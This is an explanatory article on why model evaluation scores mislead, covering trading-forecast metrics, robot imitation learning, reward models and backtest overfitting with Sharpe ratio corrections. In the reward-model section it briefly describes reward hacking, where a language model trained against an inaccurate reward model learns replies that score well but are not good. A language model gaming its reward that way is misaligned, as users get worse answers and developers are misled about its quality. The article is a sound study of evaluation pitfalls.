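| Forecaster A | D D D D S S D D S D U U U |
| Forecaster B | D S S U S S S D D S S D U |

| | Correct forecasts | F1 | Matthews correlation | PT | TT | CT | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 9 of 13 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
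| Forecaster B | 4 of 13 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The true labels give three trades, with reversals at steps 3, 7 and 11. Forecaster A opens a short position at step 1 and holds it until step 11, missing two reversals, so its single trade matches none of the three. Forecaster B wrongly forecasts "stable" most of the time but gives one correct signal during each rise and each fall. All three of its trades count as correct, even though it closes the first two one step late and the third two steps late.

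The two kinds of score can also rank real stocks differently. At ten updates, Google had a higher Matthews correlation than Nvidia (0.20 against 0.08) but a lower p (0.04 against 0.12). The kind of error also matters, because mistaking a rise for "stable" may only delay a trade, while mistaking it for a fall puts the trader on the wrong side. At 50 updates, DeepLOB mistook 39% of rises for falls in stocks whose bid-ask spread is typically several cents wide, compared with 12% in stocks whose spread is close to one cent.

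Traders often act only on confident forecasts. Averaging the results for the six narrow-spread stocks at 50 updates shows what happens as the required confidence rises:

| Minimum confidence | Forecasts kept | Matthews correlation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 91% | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 70% | 47% | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 13% | 0.63 | 0.02 |

Matthews correlation is highest when a trader uses only forecasts with at least 90% confidence, but p is highest when the trader uses every forecast. This is partly because Matthews correlation is calculated only on the forecasts that remain, which are easier, while p is calculated over all potential trades and counts each one the model skips as a failure.

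### What the transaction measure leaves out

That treatment of skipped trades is a weakness if the trader is free to wait. A model that made five perfect trades out of 100 potential ones would have a p of only 5%, although many traders would be delighted with it.

The measure also ignores how much each trade earns. Suppose every U or D in the invented sequences means a one-cent move straight after that step. Forecaster A gains one cent on its long-held short position and three more on the final rise. Forecaster B gains one, two and zero cents on its three trades and one more at the end. Both therefore earn four cents before costs, although one has a p of 0 and the other a p of 1. (Each total includes the position still open at the end.)

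A model with a perfect p can even lose money steadily. Briola and colleagues require each trade to have at least one correct signal during the rise or fall and not to close early. Suppose the price alternately rises for four steps and falls for four, moving one cent per step, and a model recognises each move only at its last step. Each trade then gains one cent and loses three before the next signal arrives. Every trade meets both conditions, so p is 1, but the trader loses two cents each time.

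A backtest simulates a trading rule on past prices and has to assume that orders go through at those prices. The measure from Briola and colleagues avoids that assumption. It still assumes that the trader always holds a position and that all trades are worth the same, although they present the method as free of assumptions. It is most useful for detecting forecasts that arrive in an unusable order, which F1 and Matthews correlation cannot do.

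### Labels that overlap with the past

A forecast can also score well because past prices partly determine the label. One common smoothed label compares the average of the next 20 mid-prices with the average of the last 20. Suppose the price was $100.00 for ten updates and has been $100.10 for the last ten, so the past average is $100.05. If the price never moves again, the future average will be $100.10 and the label may well be "up", even though the rise has already happened and nobody can profit from it.

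Lee (2024), in *Price predictability in limit order book with deep learning model*, measured the effect on Apple shares throughout 2022. DeepLOB, a deep network, was 65.9% accurate on these smoothed labels. That was only about one percentage point better than the 64.8% reached by a naive forecast, which essentially checked whether the latest price was above or below the recent average.

Lee then compared the future average with the current price instead, which removes the moves that have already happened. DeepLOB's accuracy on these labels was 54.6%, compared with 33% for guessing among three equally common classes. This shows some skill, but not whether the model could predict the direction of a move or only whether the price would move at all. Lee measured these separately. A simpler network that saw only the best buying and selling prices was 44.8% accurate overall. It was right 67.5%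 of the time about whether the price would move, but only 50.3% of the time about the direction. Although this network beat guessing by 11 points overall, a trader who bets on rises and falls would gain nothing from it.

Adding the number of shares on offer at those prices raised the accuracy of predicting direction to 71.1%. Lee doubts that even this accuracy would bring easy profits, because the traders who want to buy before a rise all compete for the same few shares.

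### Training on one horizon and testing on another

The label that best describes the task may not be the best one to train on. In *The Label Horizon Paradox*, Song, Liu and Chen (2026) trained identical networks to rank Chinese shares by future returns. In each comparison, the networks learned from returns over different periods but had to predict the same target. When the target was the return over the next full day, networks trained on returns from early in that day did best. For a 30-minute target, training on the full 30 minutes worked best. For a 90-minute target, the best training period was somewhere in between.

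Their explanation is that a longer period gives the market more time to react to the information the model has, but also more time for unrelated news to move the price. Write δ for the length of the training period and α(δ) for the share of the useful information that has reached the price by then. In a simple linear model, the squared correlation between the predictions and the target is proportional to:

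α(δ)² / [α(δ)² + K(δ + δ₀)]

K reflects how much noise enters the fitted model, and δ₀ is the initial noise. Suppose α is 0.8 after 30 minutes and 1 after 90 minutes, while the noise term grows from 0.3 to 0.9. The formula gives 0.68 for the 30-minute label and 0.53 for the 90-minute label. The 30-minute label is better for training, even though it contains less of the information, because it has much less noise.

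Even a model trained on the short label should be tested on the full-day return. For next-day returns, Song and colleagues show that a model's correlation with the target is roughly its correlation with the training label multiplied by the correlation between that label and the target. If a model's correlation with early returns is 0.12, and the correlation between early returns and full-day returns is 0.5, the model's correlation with the full-day return is only about 0.06. A developer who compares models by their scores on their own training labels will therefore tend to favour labels that are easy to predict but have little to do with the task. Contradictory "up" and "down" labels for different horizons can all be useful in training, as long as every model is evaluated on the same test.

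### Copying human drivers and robot operators

In behavioural cloning, a model's validation loss measures how much its actions differ from those in demonstrations it hasn't seen. Developers usually keep the version with the lowest validation loss, because testing every version on a road or a robot takes far longer.

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 driving models and tested them at several stages of training, both on recordings and in a simulated town. Among the half of the models with the lowest errors, squared steering error and the share of journeys completed had an absolute correlation of only 0.39. Leaving out the worst models probably weakened the correlation.

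Two of the models had similar average errors, but one crashed on every journey and the other completed most of them. The model that crashed could drive straight but made large, brief errors when turning. Such errors hardly affect an average over thousands of frames.

Better test recordings helped more than better formulas. Ordinary recordings show a car in the middle of its lane, so they don't test whether a model can recover after drifting. Codevilla and colleagues added views from cameras pointing to the left and right, and the correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.77. With only the forward camera, switching from squared to absolute error raised it to 0.61. Counting the frames where the steering was off by at least 10% of the correct angle did about as well. This count identified the best driver in 10 of 12 comparisons, compared with six for squared error. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous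 Driving* (2025) observes that later work has rarely examined the link between recorded tests and actual driving outside simplistic settings.

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, studied demonstrators who differed in skill and strategy. Six people, including two who were experienced and two beginners, each guided a robot through a task 50 times. When the task was to fit a square nut onto a rod, the best method succeeded 78% of the time after learning from all 300 demonstrations, but 84% of the time after learning from 200 demonstrations by one expert. The larger set gave worse results, probably because it included clumsier demonstrations that conflicted with each other.

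In tests by Mandlekar and colleagues, choosing the version with the lowest validation loss reduced the success rate by 10% to 100% compared with the best version from the same training run. They tested up to 40 versions per run, with 50 attempts each, so the smaller reductions may be partly luck. If all 40 versions had a true success rate of 80%, the best would still score about 91% by chance. Luck cannot explain the cases where the version with the lowest validation loss almost always failed.

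### Robots that never start

The most detailed recent test is Cowling's *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), which tests 82 trained models in 930 attempts on a real robot arm. The arm had to pick up a green ball and drop it into a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of model on 12 to 200 demonstrations and measured their errors on 25 others.

Within each kind of model, lower error went with more success, mostly because both improved as the number of training demonstrations grew. The number of demonstrations predicted success as well as the error did. Among models trained on the same number of demonstrations, the error gave no useful indication of which would succeed.

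Error was a worse guide to success when comparing different kinds of model. At 200 demonstrations, models with lower errors tended to succeed less often, with a rank correlation of +0.90 between error and success. This is weak evidence of a general reversal, because it comes from only five groups of models and some errors were measured over longer stretches of movement than others. The individual failures are more convincing. Diffusion Policy trained on uncut recordings had the lowest error of any model type but succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts.

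In 96% of that model's attempts, the arm never left its resting position. The uncut recordings begin with a pause before the demonstrator moves, so they give nearly the same image contradictory labels, "stay still" in many frames and "move" in one. A model that learns to stay still sees the same image again and stays still again. The held-out demonstrations average 535 frames, so a model that was wrong only on the frame where the arm should start moving would match the demonstrator on 99.8% of frames but never touch the ball.

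Cutting the pauses from the training recordings raised success from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70. The models' errors on held-out recordings increased slightly, although the cut and uncut recordings are not directly comparable.

Once the arm started moving, the label scores became much more useful. Two other models, SmolVLA and π0.5, had almost the same error (4.98 and 5.11) over the same length of movement. SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of all attempts and π0.5 in 73%, but counting only the attempts in which the arm moved, the rates were 71% and 73%. Cowling therefore recommends reporting separately how often a robot starts and how often it then succeeds. All these results come from one task on one inexpensive arm, and other robots may fail in other ways that cannot be seen in recordings of successful work.

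### Reward models trained on conflicting preferences

Developers train many language models with the help of a reward model, which gives each reply a score. The reward model learns from pairs of replies in which a person or another AI system has chosen the better one. In the usual Bradley–Terry formula, replies A and B with scores r(A) and r(B) have this relation:

Probability that A is preferred = e^r(A) / [e^r(A) + e^r(B)]

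If 60% of people prefer A, the best-fitting difference between the scores is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. It is 2.94 if 95% prefer A, and zero if people are evenly split. Testers usually report accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred reply gets the higher score. If people split 60–40 on every pair, no reward model can exceed 60% accuracy against their individual choices.

Whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the final language model depends on how developers use its scores. In best-of-N sampling, the language model generates several replies and the one with the highest score is used. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

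Most of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) avoids disputed preferences by having reward models pick the one acceptable reply out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The researchers then had 113 reward models choose among 16 replies to each question from other tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen replies was 0.87. The reward models ranged from poor to excellent, so the benchmark may be less reliable for choosing between two good ones.

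The result was different in reinforcement learning, where Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same language model. Before this training, the language model's average score on other tests was 54.1. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to around 60. The exceptions were reward models built from a different base model than the language model, or trained on different kinds of prompts. These did much worse, although some had top benchmark scores. An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among leading reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training.

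Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer an explanation. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. Reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. Suppose a language model writes replies A and B equally often and hardly ever writes C, and that A is best and C is worst:

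| | A | B | C | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious reward model | 0.51 | 0.49 | −1 | 3 of 3 |
| Bold reward model | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 of 3 |

The cautious reward model is perfectly accurate, but it gives A only 0.02 more than B. The bold one gives A 2 more, so its initial push towards A is about 100 times as strong. Razin and colleagues measure this spread by the variance of the rewards among the replies the language model writes. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

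They tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using an existing reward model in place of true human preferences. They squeezed that model's scores together without changing their order, which produced a reward model with 100% accuracy and a variance of 0.11. Five others had accuracies of only 59% to 66% on the language model's own replies, but variances from 0.31 to 0.63. Training with the perfectly accurate one improved the true score much more slowly than training with less accurate ones. Across this small group, the correlation with early improvement was 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for accuracy. Including a reward model designed to be accurate but slow makes accuracy look worse than it would among typical reward models.

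Accuracy matters more as training continues. An inaccurate reward model eventually leads the language model to write replies that score well but are not good, a failure known as reward hacking. One public reward model in the same study had the highest variance for every language model, and training with it raised its own scores the most, but it was too inaccurate for true quality to rise as much. The average of accuracy and variance had a correlation of 0.94 with early improvement, higher than either alone.

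Conflicting preferences probably add to the problem. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, replies that divide people get similar scores, so a reward model that represents the disagreement correctly does little to train the language model to produce one rather than the other. This is desirable when the replies are equally good, and *RewardBench 2* includes questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow" to check that reward models don't score one correct answer much higher than another. It is less desirable when people are split because many of them couldn't recognise the better reply.

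### Choosing a task-level measure

Developers should decide on the rule that turns outputs into actions before they compare models, because the same reward model scores can be excellent for picking one reply out of 16 and poor for training. In trading, the rule must cover when to open and close a position, how confident a forecast has to be, and what to do when no forecast is confident enough. Treating unused forecasts as "do nothing", rather than dropping them from the test, keeps the test cases the same for every model. Developers should choose any threshold on separate data, as with recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

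The unit of measurement should be something the user cares about, such as a completed trade, a journey or an attempt to move the ball, rather than a single forecast or video frame. Larger units make the measure more relevant but noisier. Cowling's held-out recordings contain 13,372 frames, but most of the models made only about ten attempts each. Seven successes in ten attempts give a standard error of 14 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish a good model from a slightly better one. Label scores still help testers find where a model goes wrong, particularly if they calculate them for the critical moments. Cowling cites earlier work in which errors measured only during those parts of a demonstration predicted success better.

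A simple baseline should use the same rule as the model and be measured in the same units. For price forecasts, the baseline could be Lee's comparison of the latest price with the recent average. For best-of-N sampling, it could be a random reply from the same 16, and for reinforcement learning, the language model before training. For a robot arm, it could be one recorded demonstration, replayed wherever the ball is. Without a baseline, the p of 0.15 for narrow-spread stocks is hard to interpret, because some trades will match by chance. Shuffling the forecasts and reapplying the trading rule would estimate how many.

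If the units differ in value, the measure should weight them by value. For trades, the natural weight is the money each one gains or loses. This weighting would have revealed the steady losses despite a perfect p, but it also turns the measure into a simulated return. When a developer picks the best of many simulated returns, it may be the best only by luck.

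## How does choosing models by simulated return produce false winners?

Traders can avoid many of the problems with labels by comparing the profits that models would have made on past prices. Larger losses then count for more. Nobody has to agree on a label either, because a trader who buys a share and sells it an hour later makes one definite profit or loss.

But profits over a few years depend heavily on luck, even if the simulation gets every price and cost right, which the calculations below assume.

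### The Sharpe ratio and its error

Total profit depends on how much money a model bets, so traders usually compare Sharpe ratios. The Sharpe ratio is the mean excess return divided by the standard deviation of the excess returns, where "excess" means above what a safe investment would have paid. If there are q returns a year, with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Annual Sharpe ratio = (μ / σ) × √q

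For example, a mean daily excess return of 0.04% and a standard deviation of 0.8% give an annual ratio of 0.05 × √250, or 0.79.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give the standard error of a ratio SR estimated from y years of independent, normally distributed returns:

Standard error = √[(1 + SR² / 2q) / y]

With daily returns and a true ratio of 1, SR² / 2q is only 0.002, so the standard error is close to 1 / √y. Measuring returns more often within the same year barely reduces it. After four years, the standard error is 0.5, so a true ratio of 1 is two standard errors above zero. About half of models with that true ratio would still fall short of the usual 95% margin. Such a model needs about eight years of returns to have an 80% chance of reaching it.

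One lucky trade can give a model a respectable Sharpe ratio. A model that makes a single profitable one-day trade in a year and otherwise holds cash has an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1, whether the trade earned 1% or 50%, because a bigger gain raises the mean and standard deviation of its returns in the same proportion.

Rare large losses are more dangerous, because the test period may not contain one. Suppose a model usually gains 0.05% a day, with a standard deviation of 0.1%, but loses 25% on one day in 500. Its long-run average profit is about zero, but roughly 60% of years contain no such loss, and in those years its Sharpe ratio is about 8.

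A rising market can also make a model look skilful. If the market has a Sharpe ratio of 1.2 during the test, a model that holds the market on a random 80% of days will have a ratio of about 1.07 on average, without forecasting anything.

### The best of many worthless models

Suppose a developer tests 100 independent models on a year of data each, and all of them have a true Sharpe ratio of zero. Their estimated ratios vary like draws from a standard normal distribution. If one draw has probability Φ(x) of falling below x, then N independent draws all fall below x with probability Φ(x)ᴺ. For x = 1.96 and N = 100, this is 0.975¹⁰⁰, or 8%, so there is a 92% chance that at least one worthless model appears significantly profitable.

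Bailey and colleagues approximate the expected value of the highest draw as:

E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a value, γ is about 0.577 (the Euler–Mascheroni constant) and e is about 2.718. For 100 models, the first value is 2.33, which one draw in 100 exceeds, and the second is 2.68, which one draw in 272 exceeds. The weighted average is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 = 2.53. The winner therefore has an expected annual Sharpe ratio of about 2.5 in the backtest and zero afterwards.

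With y years of data, the expected best ratio is E[max] / √y:

| Worthless models tried | 1 year of data | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 1.03 |

Solving for y gives what Bailey and colleagues call the minimum backtest length. A developer with five years of data can try at most 45 independent models, and one with two years only seven, before the expected best ratio among worthless models exceeds 1. They treat this minimum length as necessary but not sufficient, since a longer backtest can still mislead.

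They also searched for a monthly trading rule in 1,000 simulated daily prices that followed a random walk, so no rule could have worked. They varied the day of entry, the holding period, the loss at which to exit, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall, which gave 8,800 combinations. The best rule was to buy on the 11th business day and hold for four days. It had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a test that didn't account for the number of rules tried gave a less than 1% probability that the true ratio was below zero.

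The formula gives an expected best ratio of about 1.9 for 8,800 independent rules over those four years. The observed best was 1.27, which is what 100 independent rules would give, probably because so many of the rules held the same positions on the same days. If every pair of models has a correlation of ρ, the expected best ratio is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For 100 models with correlations of 0.9, this lowers the expected best in one year from 2.53 to 0.80. Counting near-copies as separate trials therefore overstates how much selection inflates the best ratio.

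### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned the best-of-N calculation into a test. It corrects for the number of trials and for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. The calculation has three steps:

1. Count the trials, N, and find the variance, V, of their Sharpe ratios.
2. Calculate the ratio that the best of N worthless models would be expected to reach, SR₀ = √V × E[max].
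3. Measure how far the chosen model's ratio, SR, exceeds SR₀, in standard errors, and convert the result into a probability.

For T returns with skewness g and kurtosis k, the last step is:

DSR = Φ{ (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √[1 − g × SR + (k − 1) × SR² / 4] }

SR and SR₀ are per period, so they are daily if the returns are daily. Skewness is negative when large losses are more common than large gains. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme returns are more common.

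If the best of 100 models has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2 over 500 days, or 0.126 a day, a test against zero gives a 99.8% probability that its true ratio is higher. But the best of 100 worthless models has an expected ratio of 0.113 a day over the same period, and testing against that benchmark lowers the probability to 62%. The model would need an annual ratio of almost 3 to pass at the usual 95% level. The number of models tried matters much more here than the shape of the returns. With a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 10, the probability would still be 61%.

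*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) shows how hard the test is to pass after a long search. Its researchers had recorded 545 trials when they evaluated their planned strategies on 139 days of data. That put SR₀ for one strategy at 0.26 a day, or about 4 a year, far above the Sharpe ratio of any strategy they tested. Most of the other trials had produced measures such as recall rather than Sharpe ratios, so the researchers calculated V from a formula instead of estimating it from the trials.

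The deflated ratio is the probability that a model whose true ratio was exactly SR₀ would have done worse than the chosen one. It is easy to misread as the probability that a model has skill. It is also stricter than necessary for independent trials. In the example, direct calculation gives a 21% chance that at least one of 100 worthless models reaches an annual ratio of 2 over two years, while a deflated ratio of 62% suggests 38%. An annual ratio of about 2.3 would pass at the 95% level by direct calculation.

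A strict test also rejects good models, so *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026) examines whether the rules that researchers use to accept strategies work and what their drawbacks are. With 100 trials, a model with an excellent true ratio of 2 would pass the deflated test only about 9% of the time on two years of data and about 61% on five years.

N, the number of trials, is the hardest input to determine. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) replaces the raw count with an estimated number of independent trials. *VST* (2026) reports a median Sharpe ratio of 0.71 for the best 20 of 852 portfolios. It treats all 852 as independent and states that this makes its benchmark an upper bound.

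White's Reality Check, a test from 2000, avoids the question by repeatedly resampling the returns of every strategy tried. If the resampling draws the same days for every strategy, it preserves the correlations between them. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) describes a later version by Hansen that is better at detecting real skill. Harvey (2013) instead proposes a "haircut", which reduces a reported Sharpe ratio to allow for the number of tests.

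### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, assess the selection process rather than the winner. They ask how often the model that did best in one half of the data falls below the median in the other half. Three models and four blocks of time are enough to show the method:

| Profit | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Total |
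|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Model C | −2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

There are six ways to pick two blocks for choosing a model and leave two for testing it:

| Blocks for choosing | Best model | Blocks for testing | Its rank there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | 3 and 4 | last |
| 1 and 3 | A | 2 and 4 | last |
| 1 and 4 | A | 2 and 3 | last |
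| 2 and 3 | C | 1 and 4 | last |
| 2 and 4 | C | 1 and 3 | last |
| 3 and 4 | B | 1 and 2 | middle |

The chosen model falls below the median in five of the six splits, so the probability of backtest overfitting is 83%. Model A has the highest total profit, but all of it comes from block 1.

Real applications use more blocks and rank models by the Sharpe ratio or whatever measure guided the choice. Bailey and colleagues recommend 16 blocks, which can be split in half in 12,870 ways. They convert each test rank into a fraction, ω = rank / (N + 1), and then into ln[ω / (1 − ω)], which is negative below the median. The probability of overfitting is the share of splits with a negative value. Keeping each block intact preserves most short-term patterns in the returns, and the method doesn't require anyone to specify how many of the models are independent.

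On the random-walk prices, the best monthly rule always had a Sharpe ratio between 1 and 2.2 in the half used to choose it. It lost money in the other half in 53% of the splits, and the probability of overfitting was 55%. Bailey and colleagues then added a real pattern by raising returns on the first five days of each month. The best rule's Sharpe ratio was 1.54, not much higher than the 1.27 on the random-walk prices, but the probability of overfitting fell to 13%.

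A value near 50% is already bad, because choosing a model at random would do about as well. Bailey and colleagues present a simulation in which the value comes close to 100%, but they had adjusted every series to have an overall Sharpe ratio of exactly zero. That adjustment, which doesn't apply to ordinary worthless models, means a gain in one half forces a loss in the other.

The estimate is also less precise than one would expect from 12,870 splits. Bailey and colleagues calculate a margin of error below one percentage point, but they treat the splits as independent. All the splits reuse the same 16 blocks, so adding more can't make up for a short price history.

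They acknowledge further limits of the probability of overfitting. Hiding failed trials distorts the ranks, and so does adding trials that were bound to fail. If all the models are skilful and about equally good, the winner will often fall below the median, so that probability is high even though any of them would make money. Developers who search for the model with the lowest probability of overfitting will overfit that measure too.

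### What happened to 888 trading algorithms

The best evidence on real backtests comes from Quantopian, a website where people wrote and tested trading algorithms. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 algorithms with their later results. According to LeCompte's summary, *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies*, the backtests covered 2010 to 2015 and the later period ran from June 2015 to February 2016. Individual backtest measures explained only 1–2% of the variation in later performance, and algorithms with higher annual returns in the backtest tended to have lower returns later.

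Overfitting is only part of the explanation, because nine months is too short to measure a Sharpe ratio well: the standard error is about 1.2. Even if no algorithm had been overfitted, the backtests would explain only about 2% of the variation in later ratios if the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.3, and about 9% if it were 0.5. The study shows that the backtests predicted the following nine months poorly, but it doesn't show how much of the earlier performance was false.

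Wiecki and colleagues also combined several backtest features to predict later performance. A portfolio chosen using these predictions on held-out data did significantly better than one of the algorithms with the highest backtest Sharpe ratios. The backtests therefore contained some useful information that choosing by the highest Sharpe ratio missed.

*In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (2025) notes that other studies of funds and trading strategies also find later performance well below the original results, though estimates of the drop vary widely. The paper derives formulas for the replication ratio, the share of a Sharpe ratio that remains on new data. A model with a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 on its training data and 0.6 on new data has a replication ratio of 40%. Even a single model's Sharpe ratio falls on new data, because fitting its parameters to past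 returns also fits some of the noise. The loss is worst when the true Sharpe ratio is low, and small increases in the true ratio then raise the replication ratio considerably.

### A Bitcoin model that almost always buys

Choosing a threshold by simulated profit creates another opportunity for selection. Yousefnezhad, Mansourfar and Feizi Derakhshi (2026), in *Forecasting Economically Significant Bitcoin Moves*, trained neural networks and other models to predict whether Bitcoin would be more than 5% higher in seven days. They set each model's threshold to maximise this profit:

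Profit = 0.05 × TP − 0.001 × (TP + FP)

In Yousefnezhad and colleagues' formula for simulated return, each correct trade earns 5% and every trade pays a 0.1% fee. A wrong trade loses only the fee, even if Bitcoin falls by 20%. After the fee, a winning trade earns 49 times what a losing one costs, although they write that losing trades cost far more than winning ones earn. Buying breaks even when the probability of a correct trade is only 2%, so the formula favours buying nearly every time.

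| Model | AUC | Trades in 205 cases | Positive cases | Profit | Profit from always buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed network | 0.632 | 197 | 38 | 1.703 | 1.695 |
| Same, with a recurrent layer | 0.531 | 193 | 38 | 1.657 | 1.695 |
| Simpler convolutional network | 0.569 | 205 | 32 | 1.395 | 1.395 |
| LSTM, a recurrent network | 0.459 | 166 | 32 | 1.284 | 1.395 |
| Random forest | 0.363 | 179 | 32 | 1.271 | 1.395 |
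| XGBoost | 0.501 | 110 | 32 | 0.740 | 1.395 |

The paper does not include the last column, which is calculated from its published counts. The proposed network beats always buying by only 0.008, which is the amount it saved in fees by skipping eight trades. It beats the simpler network by 0.308, but 0.300 of that comes from having six more positive cases in its test data. The random forest ranks cases worse than chance but still shows a large simulated profit.

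Of the proposed network's 197 trades, 38 were correct and 159 were wrong. If the wrong trades lost an average of 1.1% before fees, the entire profit would disappear. They may have lost less than that, since a rise of 4% also counts as wrong, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

Yousefnezhad and colleagues also don't make clear which data they used to set the thresholds. They mention a validation set but describe a split with only training and test periods. The random forest's threshold gave a lower profit than always buying, which suggests that they did not just pick the best threshold on the test cases.

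The 197 trades provide much less evidence than 197 independent trades would. Each lasts seven days and a new one can start every day, so neighbouring trades share most of the same price movement. The 205 cases amount to only about 30 separate weeks. This overlap also makes the AUC less certain. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives the proposed network's AUC a standard error of 0.05 if the cases are independent, but about 0.14 if only one case in seven adds new information. With the larger error, an AUC of 0.63 could easily be due to chance.

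### Random trading as a baseline

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Patterns to Predictions*, made a fairer comparison. Their method looks for recurring shapes in price charts and forecasts the next four days. Each trade is a fixed-size bet on a rise or a fall, held for four days, with a 0.1% fee when it opens and again when it closes. Every rival model had to make the same number of trades, chosen from its most confident forecasts. A random trader also made that number of trades. Otherwise, a model could earn more than the others just by trading more in a good market or paying fewer fees.

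The results for Bitcoin (185 trades) and for shares in Berkshire Hathaway (222 trades) include:

| | F1, Bitcoin | Mean return per trade, Bitcoin | F1, Berkshire | Mean return per trade, Berkshire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random trading | 0.478 | −0.26% | 0.544 | −0.04% |
| AdaRNN | 0.398 | 0.97% | 0.411 | 0.31% |
| PatchTST | 0.498 | 0.52% | 0.601 | 0.06% |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 0.594 | 1.07% | 0.573 | 0.61% |

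These returns are before the 0.2% in fees. PatchTST has the highest F1 on Berkshire but loses money after fees, while AdaRNN has one of the lowest and makes a profit. AdaRNN may have predicted a rise nearly every time, which would give a low F1 but good returns in a rising market.

Kim and colleagues report only one run of random trades for each asset. If Bitcoin typically moves about 5% in four days, the mean return of 185 random bets has a standard error of 0.37 percentage points, so a single run could easily average between −0.7% and +0.7%. The best of 15 models with no predictive skill would have an expected mean return of about 0.6%. Repeating the random trades 1,000 times would show how often they average at least 1.07% by luck.

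Comparing a model with random bets on rises and falls also doesn't show how much of its return came from the market's general rise. A more closely matched baseline keeps the model's trading dates and its number of bets in each direction, but shuffles the bets among those dates. A model that always bets on a rise would exactly match this baseline.

Some of the published figures also need correcting. Two rival models each have the same results for Bitcoin as for Apple. Their total returns after fees fit Apple's 115 trades but not Bitcoin's 185, so the Bitcoin rows are probably copies of the Apple rows.

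### How to protect against false winners

Developers should record every trial, including abandoned models, thresholds and horizons. Without such a record, outsiders can't tell skill from selection. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) describes a system that records trials automatically while a language model searches for trading strategies, so calculating the deflated Sharpe ratio doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Bailey and colleagues compare hiding trials to an old fraud in which an adviser tells half of 1,024 people that the market will rise next month and the other half that it will fall. The adviser repeats this each month with only the people who received the correct forecast, so after ten months one person has seen ten correct forecasts in a row.

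A final test period that nobody has used gives an unbiased estimate for the chosen model if the developer tests only that model, once, and reports the result whatever it is. The number of models rejected earlier doesn't bias this estimate. Bailey and colleagues object that such a test doesn't account for the number of trials, and they are right if developers return to the search after a bad result, or test several finalists and report the best.

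Keeping the test period untouched is difficult because developers already know what markets did. The Economist (2015) gives the example of a strategy that avoids bank shares in 2007 and 2008. Harvey told the magazine that the only true test is to wait and see whether a strategy works in future. Bailey and colleagues praise one team that presented a strategy at a conference and promised to publish its results six months later. Waiting removes hindsight, but six months of returns still give a noisy estimate of the annual Sharpe ratio, with a standard error of 1.4.

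Confidence intervals have to allow for overlapping trades. For seven-day trades that start every day, the usual formula understates the standard error of the mean return by a factor of about √7, or 2.6. Developers can instead resample blocks of several weeks, or use standard errors designed for correlated returns. *OOM-RL II* (2026) notes that such standard errors don't correct for choosing a favourable period to report.

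Label-based scores help show where a profit came from. If a model makes money but its forecasts are no better than chance, the profit probably came from a rising market, a few large trades or luck. Label-based scores can also use the days when the model didn't trade, so they depend less on a few large gains. But developers who try 100 models and report the highest AUC are also selecting for luck, so the count of trials should include models compared on label-based scores.

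## What if the simulation itself is wrong?

Longer backtests and a full count of trials reduce the role of luck in a simulated return. They don't help if the simulation includes trades the model couldn't have made, or gives the model information that wasn't yet available. If the simulated trading costs are wrong, even ten thousand simulated years will produce a very precise but incorrect estimate of the return.

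### Fees, spreads and orders that never fill

Suppose the best offer to buy a share is $99.99 and the best offer to sell is $100.01. A trader who wants to trade at once sends a market order, which buys at $100.01 or sells at $99.99. The two-cent gap is the bid-ask spread. Buying and then selling costs the trader the whole spread, about 2 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the price. Brokers and exchanges charge fees on top.

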